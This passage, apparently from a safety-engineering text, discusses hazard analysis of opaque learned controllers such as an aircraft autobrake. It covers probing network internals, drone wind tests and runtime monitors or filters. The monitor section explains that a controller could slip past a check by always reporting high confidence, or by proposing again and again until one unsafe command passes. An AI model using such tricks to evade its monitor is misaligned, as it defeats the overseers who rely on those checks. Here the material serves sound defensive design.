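The team had used STPA's vocabulary but had not carried out most of its activities. Thomas and Young give three main reasons: the project had no experienced facilitator, the team had no formal training in STPA, and nobody had written a plan for reviews and quality control. In the team's defence, they note that SAE did not publish the standard until March 2025. Thomas helped develop STPA and has an interest in showing that the fault lay with the project rather than the method. But it is easy to check whether a document is missing, and 57 zeros are hard to explain as a matter of opinion. For projects with serious consequences, Thomas and Young recommend certified practitioners, a written plan and a formal sign-off by the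 lead STPA engineer.

Such an audit would catch a careless analysis of the autobrake, for example one with no loss scenarios. It would be less useful for judging how well the team understood the design. The scores measure whether the team carried out and documented each activity, so a diligent team could score well and still have no explanation for the autobrake's behaviour. The reviewer might then mistake a complete set of documents for an understanding of the design, which is the same danger as with the test results.

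### Recording a cause that nobody has established

The analyst therefore has to record which causes are unknown. Stoll does this for ordinary gaps, marking missing values "tbd" and printing unresolved safety issues in red. Some entries are questions, such as who is responsible for a constraint. An analyst can treat an unestablished cause the same way. Writing "flawed process model" would suggest that somebody had found the cause, and choosing the most plausible explanation would hide that it was a guess.

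An entry for the bench test in which a brief zero in the wheel-speed signal stopped the braking could look as follows.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unsafe control action | The autobrake does not brake during the landing roll (UCA-1) |
| Established | Braking stopped in every bench test in which all wheel speeds read zero for half a second |
| Not established | Why braking stopped |
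| Possible explanations | The autobrake registers a stop, a broken sensor or a locked wheel, or it responds in a way that nobody has thought of |
| Reason the cause is unknown | Engineers have found no readable process model and do not know whether there is one |
| Tests that could narrow it down | A zero from one wheel only; shorter and longer zeros; a zero while another sensor shows that the aircraft is moving |
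| Restriction until then | No landings on runways where braking by hand after such a failure would come too late |
| When to reopen the entry | After any change to the wheel-speed sensors, their filtering or the autobrake |
| Person responsible | The reviewer who approved the restriction |

The phrase "in a way that nobody has thought of" should stay in the entry even if the tests rule out two of the three named explanations. Without it, the third would look proven when the tests had only failed to rule it out. If the airline later proposes a new wheel-speed sensor, a reviewer who opens this record will find an unanswered question about that signal and a reason to ask for new tests.

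## Finding causes through training records, network internals and tests

An engineer can still investigate a fault after recording its cause as "not established." In a bench test, the opaque autobrake stopped braking when every wheel speed read zero for half a second, and nobody knows why. The developers' training records may show what the network could have learned. Measurements inside the network may show what it detects, and further tests may show which conditions make it fail. None of these is a process model, but each can supply part of a loss scenario.

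### Control loops for the developers

Until recently, few analysts examined how learned components were developed. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed the use of STPA on systems that contain machine learning in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Their keyword search returned 144 papers, and they kept the 31 that combined the two subjects, published between 2015 and 2023. Road vehicles were the most common subject. Only two of the 31 papers modelled the development process as well as the finished system, and none examined anything smaller than a whole component. Qi and colleagues considered this a serious gap, because a learned component may fail because of its data, architecture or training, and an analyst who studies only the failure in operation may never trace it to those causes.

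Their remedy, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for preparing the data, training the model and evaluating it. The example, which closely resembles the autobrake, is a car's emergency braking system, controlled by a network trained through reinforcement learning. In the added loops, the developers are the controllers. They choose the simulated traffic and the reward, the score that the network is trained to maximise. They then choose the network's architecture and training settings, and plan the evaluation. Any of these choices can be an unsafe control action, for example when a developer writes a reward that leaves out a secondary goal.

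Training records can suggest what to test. Suppose the autobrake's developers rewarded short stops and deducted points for braking during take-off, but only when brake pressure exceeded a certain level. An analyst who reads the reward function can see, without any knowledge of the network, that training did not penalize light braking all the way down the runway, and so has a reason to test for it.

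Much of the rest of DeepSTPA's output is more general. One of its unsafe control actions is a gap between the network's estimate of an action's value and the true value. The listed causes are poor generalisation, too much or too little exploration, inefficient use of training examples, and rewards that come too rarely. The remedies include more varied data and extra reward signals. An engineer could write the same list for almost any controller trained in this way. It gives places to look for causes, but it doesn't identify any situation on the road in which the brakes would fail.

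### What developers control and what they do not

In 2024, Rismani and colleagues turned their three case studies into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) for people with no training in system safety. They had analysed the sepsis alert, the insulin controller, and image generators that artists use to make storyboards. They drew three control diagrams for each system, covering different parts of its development and use.

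The sepsis study contains an example of a cause that an analyst can find in the records. The alert is meant to precede doctors' suspicions, but the team preparing the data might select clinical variables that already reflect those suspicions. For instance, if doctors order a certain blood test mainly when they are worried, a model given the order as an input could learn to detect their worry. It would score well on old records but give no early warning in the ward. An analyst can see this possibility from the list of variables, even before training starts.

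Rismani and colleagues also found that it is hard to draw an STPA system boundary around the model itself, because the boundary is supposed to enclose things that somebody can influence. Developers control the architecture and the data, but they do not control what the model learns from them and sometimes do not understand it. Even so, the guideline specifies what is inside the controller, giving a reinforcement learning agent "a map of the environment" as its process model and a reward model as its control algorithm. Neither follows from the development records. Training maximised the reward, but the finished policy may contain no trace of it.

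Work since DeepSTPA and PHASE has put more weight on the data. A report from the US National Academies, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), treats the training examples as a learned component's specification, in place of the written one a conventional component would have. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. The report recommends that a separate team gather the data for verification, and that engineers check whether a component has learned accidental correlations. For example, one program for telling bears from dogs had learned to treat snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

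For the autobrake, engineers could take every signal recorded during training and calculate how well each one alone predicts touchdown. The weight-on-wheels switches should predict it well. If the dip in supply voltage from the electric pumps predicts it equally well, the engineers have found a candidate cue without guessing. But the calculation cannot show which of the two signals the design came to use, because both were available on every landing. It also misses any signal that nobody recorded, so a log of voltages would not reveal that a design responds to the jolt of the landing gear.

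### Why a large kernel is not a belief

DeepSTPA also covers the network's internals, with each layer drawn as a separate box in the control structure. A convolutional layer slides a small window, the kernel, across an image and calculates one number at each position. The stride is the distance the window moves each time. One unsafe control action that Qi and colleagues list is using a kernel or stride that is too large, so that the layer extracts too little information.

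The size of the network's kernel might well explain why a braking system misses a small object, but it isn't a process model flaw in any useful sense. A developer fixes the size before training, and no feedback changes it afterwards. It is the same whether the road is clear or blocked, so it cannot be right on one occasion and wrong on the next. In this respect it resembles the gains of an industrial regulator. The network's estimate of how much reward each action will bring is a better candidate, because it changes with every observation and determines the choice of action. However, it only estimates how good braking would be, so an analyst who finds it too low still doesn't know whether the network missed the car in front or misjudged its speed.

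Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA. They compared the two on six attributes and rated the identification of hazards and causes "partially" for STPA and "comprehensively" for DeepSTPA, their own method, which they also rated as more time-consuming and difficult. They note that the result is unsurprising, since a diagram with more control actions yields more unsafe ones. They made these ratings without independent analysts or a list of known hazards to check against, so the longer list could still omit an important failure.

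### A plan inside a puzzle player

Finding something in a network that functions like a belief takes a different kind of experiment, usually with a linear probe. Researchers record the network's internal values in many situations, note some fact about each situation, and fit a weighted sum of the values that predicts the fact. If the probe also predicts the fact in new recordings, the network contains that information in an accessible form. The researchers then change the internal values and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

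In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did both with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had learned from 250 million moves, without being given a model of the game or programmed to plan.

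Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether and in which direction a box would later leave it, and from which side, if any, the agent would next step onto it. They used 3,000 games for training and another 1,000 for testing. Each probe received only the 32 internal values belonging to one square, yet it predicted these moves far better than a probe that received the picture of the board. This comparison matters because a probe that does equally well on the raw input may have worked out the answer by itself. The decoded plans improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move.

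They then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the required direction to the start of the long route. An attempt succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels of each type and, for comparison, also added random patterns of similar strength.

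| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way: probe's pattern | Random pattern | Agent pushes the box the long way: probe's pattern | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns also sometimes sent the agent the long way, and their effects varied widely, so a change in behaviour after tampering proves little unless researchers compare it with the effects of random patterns. With that comparison, the evidence that the agent has a plan is strong. The decoded quantity changes as the game goes on, corresponds to future moves outside the network and affects the next command, as a process model in a loss scenario must. Leveson and Thomas count predictions among a controller's beliefs, so a plan of this kind counts as a belief.

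Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further with a network of the same design. It has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. They inspected all of them and identified 59 that store future paths. When they erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of puzzles solved dropped by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the drop was still 41.3%.

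Taufeeque and colleagues could also redirect the agent by changing individual channels. This worked in 86.3% of attempts for the channels that track boxes, compared with 82.5% for earlier probes. For the agent's own movements, it worked in 53.2% of attempts, compared with 20.7% for the probes. They explain that the probes had put weight on channels that were only correlated with the plan. This can happen because a probe is fitted only to predict, so it can use any channel that improves its predictions.

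The researchers' most useful finding for a hazard analyst is how the network chooses between routes. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, which favoured short routes. The network extends candidate routes a few squares at a time from both ends and tends to take the one that joins up first. This is usually the shorter route, but the path channels do not compare lengths. Knowing this, they could make the agent take the longer of two routes. The result is very nearly a loss scenario, because understanding the mechanism led them to a failure that the agent's ordinary success would not have suggested.

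The researchers needed favourable conditions to get this far. The network is small, its channels line up with the squares of the board, and the researchers knew all the rules of the game. Even then, 21 of the 96 channels have no label because nobody could tell what they do.

### Probes in drones, robots and cars

In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained one small network, with 2,084 adjustable numbers, to fly quadrotors it had never encountered. It flew ten real ones, weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. A heavy drone with weak motors needs different commands from a light one with strong motors, and the network is not told which kind it is flying. They fitted a linear probe to the network's 16 memory values, using 100 new flights for each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors. The probe recovered the ratio of thrust to weight with an R² of 0.949, where 1 would be perfect, and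 the estimate improved during the flight.

This is a more substantial belief about weight than a regulator's gains can provide, because feedback updates it. Problems with the feedback can therefore also make it wrong. The researchers saw slow oscillations in height on some of the real drones. Those drones received their velocity directly from a motion-capture system, and the researchers suspected that the readings arrived late. Adding a delay of 10 to 30 milliseconds in simulation produced the same oscillations.

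The loss scenario would be that velocity feedback arrives late, so the network misjudges how the drone responds to its commands and gives too much or too little thrust. The delay experiment supports the connection between late feedback and incorrect thrust. The misjudgment is still a plausible hypothesis, because Eschmann and colleagues used the probe to show that the information exists in the network's memory, but did not alter the memory values to see whether the thrust changed accordingly. Reading the probe during an oscillation would be an easy next step. If the decoded ratio rises and falls with the height, that would support the misjudgment hypothesis. If it stays constant, the cause is probably elsewhere.

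Larger systems give similar results. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Probes recovered the robot arm's position from the networks' internal values with an R² between 0.81 and 1.00, and changing those values shifted the movements smoothly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), researchers at Purdue University studied a network that plans a car's path from a single camera. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the internal values as features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features matched the car's speed, braking and intended route, and turning individual features up or down changed the planned braking steadily in one direction.

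An autoencoder can reveal features of an opaque autobrake that engineers wouldn't think to look for with a probe. Engineers have to choose what a probe looks for, so they would fit one for "supply voltage has dipped" only if they already suspected the pumps. With an autoencoder, they extract the features first and then work out what each one responds to. The unexpected features can be the most interesting. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), which connects the concepts inside driving networks to their predictions, found that learned correlations with no clear causal basis frequently affected those predictions.

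### Information that a controller has and does not use

A robot can contain the right information and still do the wrong thing. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot policies that take written instructions. In ten simulated scenes with six objects each, they changed only the instruction, so that it named a different object within reach. The robots went for the newly named object in 0.5% to 13% of trials and for the originally named object in 86.5% to 98.3%. Two of the policies behaved similarly on real robots.

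The researchers fitted probes to those two policies, and the probes identified the newly requested object with essentially perfect accuracy. But the instruction seldom determined which object the robot picked up. It did have some influence, since replacing it with a random sentence cut one policy's success on a set of tasks from 98% to 11.7%. An analyst who relied only on the probes would have written "the robot knows which object to fetch" and looked for the fault in the gripper.

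The probes' perfect accuracy may not be impressive. They read the part of the network that processes the instruction, and the instruction names the object, so they may only have detected information passing through from the input. Similarly, engineers who find "weight on wheels" in the first layer of an autobrake network may have found only the input signal.

Accuracy can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the others. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) corrects for this with a measure called recovery:

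recovery = (accuracy − share of the commonest answer) / (1 − share of the commonest answer)

Suppose the aircraft is moving in 90% of the recorded moments. Always guessing "moving" would then be right 90% of the time. A probe for "stopped" that is right 95% of the time has a recovery of (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.5, so it closes only half the gap between that fixed guess and a perfect reading.

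### Looking for "stopped" in the autobrake

The engineers could use these methods to investigate why, on the workbench, a brief zero in the wheel speeds ends the braking. They thought the autobrake might be registering the zero as a stop, a broken sensor or a locked wheel. With access to the network, they could fit a probe for "stopped" and read its output while the wheel speeds are zero.

On most landings, the wheel speed reads zero exactly when the aircraft has stopped, so a probe fitted to ordinary landings may detect "wheel speed is zero" rather than "the aircraft has stopped". The engineers need recordings in which only one of these is true, such as skids with locked wheels, and an independent measurement of the aircraft's speed to label them correctly.

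The engineers then feed in the brief zero, push the internal values back towards "moving", and watch the brake command. If braking resumes, and random changes of the same strength don't have this effect, the autobrake probably treats the zero as a stop. The engineers can fix this by requiring a second signal to confirm a stop. If braking doesn't resume, they can try the same test with "sensor broken" and "wheel locked". If all three fail, the entry "in a way that nobody has thought of" becomes more likely.

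Probing a network's internals reveals more than testing from outside, but it does not fully separate a wrong belief from a wrong rule. For example, a thermostat might add 2 degrees to an accurate reading and compare the result with a threshold of 22. When the room is at 20 degrees, its internal value is 22. If engineers fit a probe to predict the true room temperature from that value, the probe will subtract 2 and report 20. This hides the thermostat's error because the error is always present in the data used for fitting. An error that occurs only in certain situations, such as a skid, remains visible as long as the probe was fitted on data from other situations.

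One way around this is to fit a decoder in one setting and use it in another. *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) describes such an experiment, with a decoder that translates a drone controller's internal values into physical quantities such as mass and arm length. The researchers trained the controller in simulation and measured the real drone separately, on scales and a motor test bench. If the decoded mass differs from the measured mass, something has changed between simulation and reality, but the fault could be in either the decoder or the controller.

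### Test flights past a tree

Many engineers will be unable to access or interpret a network's internal values. RL-STPA, which Senczyszyn and colleagues published in April 2026, relies on testing instead. Engineers look for loss scenarios by disturbing the system and recording what goes wrong, then feed the findings back into training.

The simulated delivery drone flies through a forest using a laser scanner, satellite positioning and motion sensors. Its network trained for 20 million steps. The mission has three subtasks: taking off and flying to a point, avoiding obstacles, and descending and landing. The method allows for many kinds of disturbance, including noisy or delayed sensors, slow motors and fog, but the published results cover only wind and the arrangement of trees, and only during obstacle avoidance. In these tests, the drone started at a fixed distance from the obstacle and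 had to reach the same distance on the other side.

Senczyszyn and colleagues made 20 flights in each of three conditions: one tree without wind, a cluster of three trees without wind, and one tree in a wind of 9 metres per second. Their success rates at the other wind speeds are also consistent with 20 flights each. The last column below gives the highest failure rate compatible with the results at 95% confidence, assuming 20 flights in each condition.

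| Condition | Success rate | Failures in 20 flights | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 100% | 0 | 14% |
| One tree, 2.25 m/s | 100% | 0 | 14% |
| One tree, 4.5 m/s | 95% | 1 | 22% |
| One tree, 9 m/s | 55% | 9 | 65% |
| One tree, 18 m/s | 40% | 12 | 78% |
| Three trees, no wind | 90% | 2 | 28% |

The results don't support the paper's conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its basic training, with obstacles of constant size and wind up to 4.5 metres per second.

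Twenty successes in a row are weaker evidence than they appear. If the drone fails with probability p on each flight, the chance of 20 successes is (1 − p)²⁰, which is about 0.05 for p = 0.14. So a drone that crashes on one flight in seven would still pass such a test about one time in twenty. The drone failed once in wind of 4.5 metres per second, the top of the supposedly safe range. Pooling all 60 flights up to that wind speed lowers the upper limit on the failure rate from 14% to about 8%, but only if wind makes no difference within the range, which is hard to defend given what happens at 9 metres per second. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one flight in a thousand fails, engineers would need about 3,000 flights without a failure, which is quite feasible in a simulator.

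The definition of success is a bigger problem. Senczyszyn and colleagues list coming closer than 0.25 metres to an obstacle as a separate hazard, yet they counted flights in still air that came this close as successes. STPA assumes worst-case conditions, and a small gust at the wrong moment would be enough to turn a near miss into a collision, so the drone was already unsafe in the easiest test. More flights would not correct this, since 3,000 near misses would also have given a success rate of 100%.

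### Why the drone hits trees in the wind

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures at 9 metres per second mainly to avoiding manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. This identifies the type of unsafe control action but not its cause. They acknowledge that their method finds statistical correlations between conditions and failures, and that causal understanding of the network's decisions "remains limited".

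They are too modest about the cause of the higher failure rate. They set the wind speed themselves and varied only that, keeping the single tree, so the wind very likely caused the increase. Records from ordinary operation would be harder to interpret, because wind may coincide with other conditions, as wet runways can with a particular type of pump.

The same principle works for single objects. *What Do They See?* (2026) describes how researchers edited objects out of the camera images in 210 driving scenes to measure how much each object influences the path that a driving network plans. As one would hope, vehicles and pedestrians in the car's way had the most influence, and traffic lights had a lot for their size. But in some scenes the network responded strongly to objects that a human driver would ignore. An analyst can include each of these objects as a trigger in a loss scenario without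 explaining why the network responds to it.

The wind tests do not show how the wind leads to the collision, and the choice of repair depends on this. At least three explanations are possible.

| Possible explanation | Repair | Test in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The position readings lag behind when the wind moves the drone | Faster sensors | Give the network the drone's true position without delay |
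| The network does not allow for being blown sideways | Training in wind | Retrain in wind and repeat the flights |
| The network responds properly, but the motors are too weak to hold the path | Stronger motors or a lower wind limit | Let a conventional controller fly the same drone in the same wind |

Senczyszyn and colleagues chose the second repair. They added training stages of 3 million steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, and left the results for a later paper. Their choice is a reasonable first guess, since the drone had not had enough exposure to wind. But if the motors are the problem, retraining will not help at 18 metres per second. A test with the conventional controller would quickly show whether they are.

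Such tests can fill in some of the missing steps. They work best when the candidate cause is outside the network, in a sensor or a motor, because engineers can replace that part and leave the rest unchanged. A flight test may not distinguish between two explanations that both lie inside the network, such as misestimating the drift and estimating it correctly but responding too late.

A correlation is also a poor guide to untested conditions. The drone succeeded in 95% of flights at 4.5 metres per second and 55% at 9, and an engineer can estimate the rate at 6 by drawing a line between the two. An engineer who knew the mechanism could do better. If the motors set the limit, failures should begin fairly abruptly at the speed where thrust runs out, and a heavier package should lower that speed. Without a known mechanism, a heavier package is just another untested condition, as is a wet tree,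 a different rotor or a gust instead of a steady wind. The National Academies similarly say that the validity of learned components in general depends on the training data covering every important way in which conditions can vary, which engineers cannot check before deployment.

The correlation between wind and failure may be enough to set an operating limit. Engineers can forbid flights in strong wind without knowing why the drone fails there, provided that they count near misses as failures, fly often enough to support the limit, and set it with a margin below the lowest wind speed at which problems appear. A person or system must then measure the wind and enforce the limit, including when a gust arrives while the drone is flying around a tree.

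## Enforcing safety constraints from outside the opaque component

Like the delivery drone's wind limit, the autobrake's controller constraints must be enforced during operation. Engineers can do this with a runtime monitor, a simple, readable device that checks each command from the opaque controller and overrides the unsafe ones. The monitor's designers don't have to explain why the autobrake might brake during take-off, as long as the monitor detects a take-off and blocks the brake command.

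Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one that takes over when safety is at risk. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adopts it for systems with learned components, because neither testing nor verification alone can guarantee that engineers have anticipated everything such a system will do. Testing is still useful because engineers can use the failures it reveals to set the monitor's thresholds, such as the drone's wind limit.

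### One pass through the loop

The monitor sits between the opaque autobrake and the brakes and repeats four steps many times a second. For constraint C-2, which forbids braking during a normal take-off, they are:

1. The autobrake sends a proposed command, such as full brake pressure, to the monitor.
2. The monitor estimates the true context from its own sensors. If the throttle levers are at take-off power and the speed is rising, it registers a take-off.
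3. It checks whether the proposed command would break a constraint in that context.
4. If the command is safe, the monitor passes it on to the brakes. Otherwise it sends a backup action, in this case zero brake pressure.

To enforce constraint C-1, which requires braking after a landing, the monitor must check for a missing brake command. It applies a fixed, moderate brake pressure if the crew has armed the autobrake, the aircraft is rolling fast on the ground with the throttle levers at idle, and no brake command arrives.

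If the monitor is sound, the safety argument does not depend on the opaque component's design. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper limit on the probability of a safety violation that holds for any controller behind the monitor, even a hostile one. An airline could therefore retrain the autobrake without repeating the safety argument. A worse controller would only make the monitor intervene more often.

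The proof requires a reliable estimate of the system's state, a verified backup, and wiring that gives the controller no other route to the actuators. The monitor also must not rely on the controller's reports about itself. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a rule waives the check when the controller reports high confidence, so a controller could avoid the check by always reporting high confidence.

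Some AI systems also generate a new proposal whenever a monitor rejects one, which gives the monitor more chances to pass an unsafe proposal by mistake. Suppose the monitor wrongly passes 5% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent. The chance that it passes at least one of ten unsafe proposals is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and for 50 proposals it is about 92%. Wan and colleagues recommend that the monitor first work out the whole set of safe commands from the state of the system, and then accept only commands in that set. Further proposals then do not raise the chance that the monitor accepts an unsafe command.

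### When a switching monitor has to act

The simplest monitor leaves the opaque controller in charge until the last safe moment and then switches to a backup controller. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 15 m/s towards a parked fuel truck. Its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s², and half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the start of braking. The aircraft needs

distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

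to stop, which is 15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 5) = 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 m. The monitor must therefore act when the truck is 30 metres away. If it acts at 29 metres, the aircraft hits the truck at about 3 m/s.

This calculation assumes perfect sensors. A real monitor has to allow for the worst error its sensors might make, and each row of the table adds one more allowance to those above it.

| Allowance | Calculation | Monitor must act at |
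|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 + 22.5 | 30 m |
| The true speed may be 1 m/s higher than the reading | 8 + 25.6 | 33.6 m |
| The true distance may be 2 m shorter than the reading | 8 + 25.6 + 2 | 35.6 m |
| A wet surface may reduce braking to 4 m/s² | 8 + 32 + 2 | 42 m |

The wet surface makes the largest difference and is also the hardest to measure, because the monitor can't observe how well the tyres grip until the aircraft brakes. If engineers designed the monitor for a wet surface at all times, it would stop the aircraft on dry days when the opaque controller was about to brake or turn away in time.

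### Filters that change the command as little as possible

A filter adjusts the opaque controller's command instead of replacing the controller. Hobbs and colleagues chose this form for the neural network in their hypothetical formation flight. Their filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

u_act = argmin ‖u_des − u‖², subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for every constraint i

Here x is the state of the aircraft, u_des is the command the network proposes, and u_act is the command the filter sends. The filter picks the command u closest to u_des among those that satisfy the constraints, so a proposal that already satisfies them goes through unchanged.

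The constraints keep the aircraft inside a safe set, which consists of the states in which every safety function hᵢ(x) is zero or more. This set has to exclude some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is still at the minimum distance from its leader but closing too fast to avoid a collision. Each constraint BCᵢ ≥ 0 requires that

rate of change of hᵢ + α(hᵢ) ≥ 0

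where α is a function that is zero at zero and increases from there. The safety function may fall while it is large, but not once it reaches zero.

For the taxiing aircraft, h can be the distance to the truck minus the distance needed to stop. Suppose for simplicity that the brakes respond at once, so the aircraft needs 22.5 metres to stop from 15 m/s. If α(h) is h per second, the filter allows any acceleration up to 5 × (h / 15 − 1) m/s² at that speed. The table shows four separate situations, all at 15 m/s, in which the opaque controller proposes zero acceleration.

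| Distance to the truck | h | Highest acceleration allowed | Command the filter sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5 m | 30 m | +5 m/s² | Keep the speed constant |
| 37.5 m | 15 m | 0 | Keep the speed constant |
| 30 m | 7.5 m | −2.5 m/s² | Brake at 2.5 m/s² |
| 22.5 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | Brake at 5 m/s² |

A switching monitor would do nothing until 22.5 metres and then brake fully, whereas the filter brakes earlier and more gently. But the filter needs more computing power and its commands can jump rapidly back and forth, so *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) favours switching for systems with limited hardware. A switching monitor can also alternate rapidly between controllers, and Hobbs and colleagues describe a latched version that keeps the backup in control until the system meets a set condition.

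Handing control back to the opaque component can cause problems in either form. Suppose the monitor holds the brakes off while an opaque autobrake commands braking. If the autobrake accumulates error, as a PID controller can, it may brake much too hard when the monitor stops overriding it. Engineers can test for this by overriding the autobrake on a workbench and recording its first commands afterwards.

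### A filter on a fighter jet

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe flight tests of a related system on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. The system blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and gives the backup more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit. In 14 tests, it enforced limits on altitude, position and g-force, including when pilots tried to break them. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the system prevented both.

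The g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, although limiting the command prevented any overshoot in the researchers' simplified model of the aircraft. The excess did no harm, but it shows that the mathematical guarantee applies to the model and only approximately to the aircraft. The tests are also indirect evidence about AI, because a human pilot was flying. A pilot who tries to break the limits is a demanding test, but a neural network could produce rapid or odd combinations of commands that no pilot would try.

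### Loss scenarios for the monitor

The monitor makes STPA's fourth step possible again, because engineers can read its process model and its rules. In their 2022 analysis, Hobbs and colleagues list nine causes for an unsafe command from the monitor, but only one for an unsafe command from the neural network, which is training that did not take safety constraints into account. Five of the nine are below, with the requirements they derived.

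| Cause of an unsafe command from the monitor | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The aircraft is outside the conditions for which engineers designed the monitor | The monitor must work throughout the permitted range of flight conditions |
| A position report is wrong | The monitor must compare its inputs with recent values and the aircraft's limits, and alert the safety pilot if they are unreasonable |
| A fault stops the network's commands from arriving | The monitor must use the last command it received |
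| Somebody has entered the wrong flight boundary or separation distance | The units must be obvious to the operator, and the system must check the values |
| The monitor sends a speed in feet per second to a device that expects knots | Both devices must use the same units and format |

The monitor's list is longer because the analysts could explain how the monitor might go wrong, not because it is more dangerous than the network. Each explanation led to a repair. Hobbs and colleagues also put further protection around the monitor. A separate device hands control to a safety pilot if the aircraft exceeds limits such as its maximum roll rate, and the pilot can take over at any time.

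Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, propose a similar approach for everyday software. They treat the learned model as an inherently "unreliable" part, design controllers around it to prevent hazards, and then analyse those controllers for unsafe actions. Their example is a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With help from a language model, they listed 1,159 hazards, such as recommending a trail in dangerous conditions, and merged them into 50. They designed controllers for three of these, including a dashboard for staff to monitor the system. They then analysed the dashboard and found that nothing ensured anyone would look at it regularly. This is a position paper with one worked example, so it doesn't show whether the safeguards work.

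### A supervisor for warehouse robots

Negri, who heads a robot safety centre at Amazon Robotics, proposes a more complex monitor based on an STPA of a warehouse robot. The robot carries goods among people at up to 2 m/s and uses a neural network to interpret its laser scanner and camera. It must stay further from a person than its braking distance, and it must slow to 1 m/s within two metres of a person and to 0.5 m/s within one metre.

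Several of Negri's loss scenarios involve no broken part. In one, a passing robot blocks the laser scanner for 67 milliseconds just as a person steps into the blind spot. In another, a fleet designed for 20 robots grows to 50, and the processing delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At 2 m/s, the extra delay adds about 32 centimetres to the stopping distance. A change in the lighting can also reduce the network's accuracy over several months without triggering an alarm.

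The original robot design can only continue normally or make an emergency stop. The proposed supervisor would watch for unfamiliar inputs, growing delays and failing sensors, predict the risk a short time ahead, and choose a proportionate response, such as slowing down. Negri's summary lists all eight safety requirements as satisfied, but this refers to the design on paper. In March 2026 the simulation work was still in progress, and Amazon had not scheduled a 30-day trial with ten robots.

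The proposal also relies on the neural network to detect people, with a target of detecting at least 98% of hazards in test scenarios. If the network misses a person and the supervisor does not flag the image as unusual, the only remaining protection is the robot's original proximity check. The protection would be stronger if the supervisor could measure the distance to a person independently of the network.

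### Landing logic at Warsaw

Engineers can get a monitor's process model wrong even when they can read it. The Airbus A320's landing logic works much like a monitor. It checks the pilots' commands for reverse thrust and for the ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to help slow the aircraft. Both are dangerous in flight, so the logic blocks them until it registers the aircraft as on the ground.

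On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain with a strong tailwind. According to Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the aircraft's logic allowed the spoilers to open only if each main landing gear leg was compressed by a load of at least 6,300 kilograms, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers required both legs to be compressed.

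The pilots banked the aircraft to counter a crosswind, so the right leg touched down first, 770 metres along the runway. The logic did not register the left leg as down, and so did not release the spoilers and reversers, until nine seconds and 755 metres later. The wheel brakes followed about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the end of the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died.

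Once the logic had registered the landing, the aircraft slowed by about 2.1 m/s² on average. Had it slowed at that rate from first contact, it would have stopped after about 1,820 metres, some 200 metres before the end of the runway. This estimate is rough, because brakes grip less while the wings still carry much of the weight, but it suggests that the aircraft might have stopped on the runway without the delay. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, because the crew had landed too fast and could still have abandoned the landing. It also found that the aircraft's design had limited the crew's use of the brakes and gave them no way to override the logic in an emergency. It recommended that Airbus study such an override.

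An analyst can trace this delay to the logic's process model, which would be impossible with an opaque controller. That model treated the aircraft as on the ground only if both landing gear legs were compressed or the wheels were turning fast. After a banked landing on a wet runway, neither condition might be met for several seconds. Flight recorder data show that the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, had read at or near zero since first contact. Engineers could therefore consider using that reading, accepting one compressed leg, or giving the crew an override. Each change would make it easier for the reversers to open in the air, for example after a bounce, so engineers would have to weigh that risk against the risk of delay.

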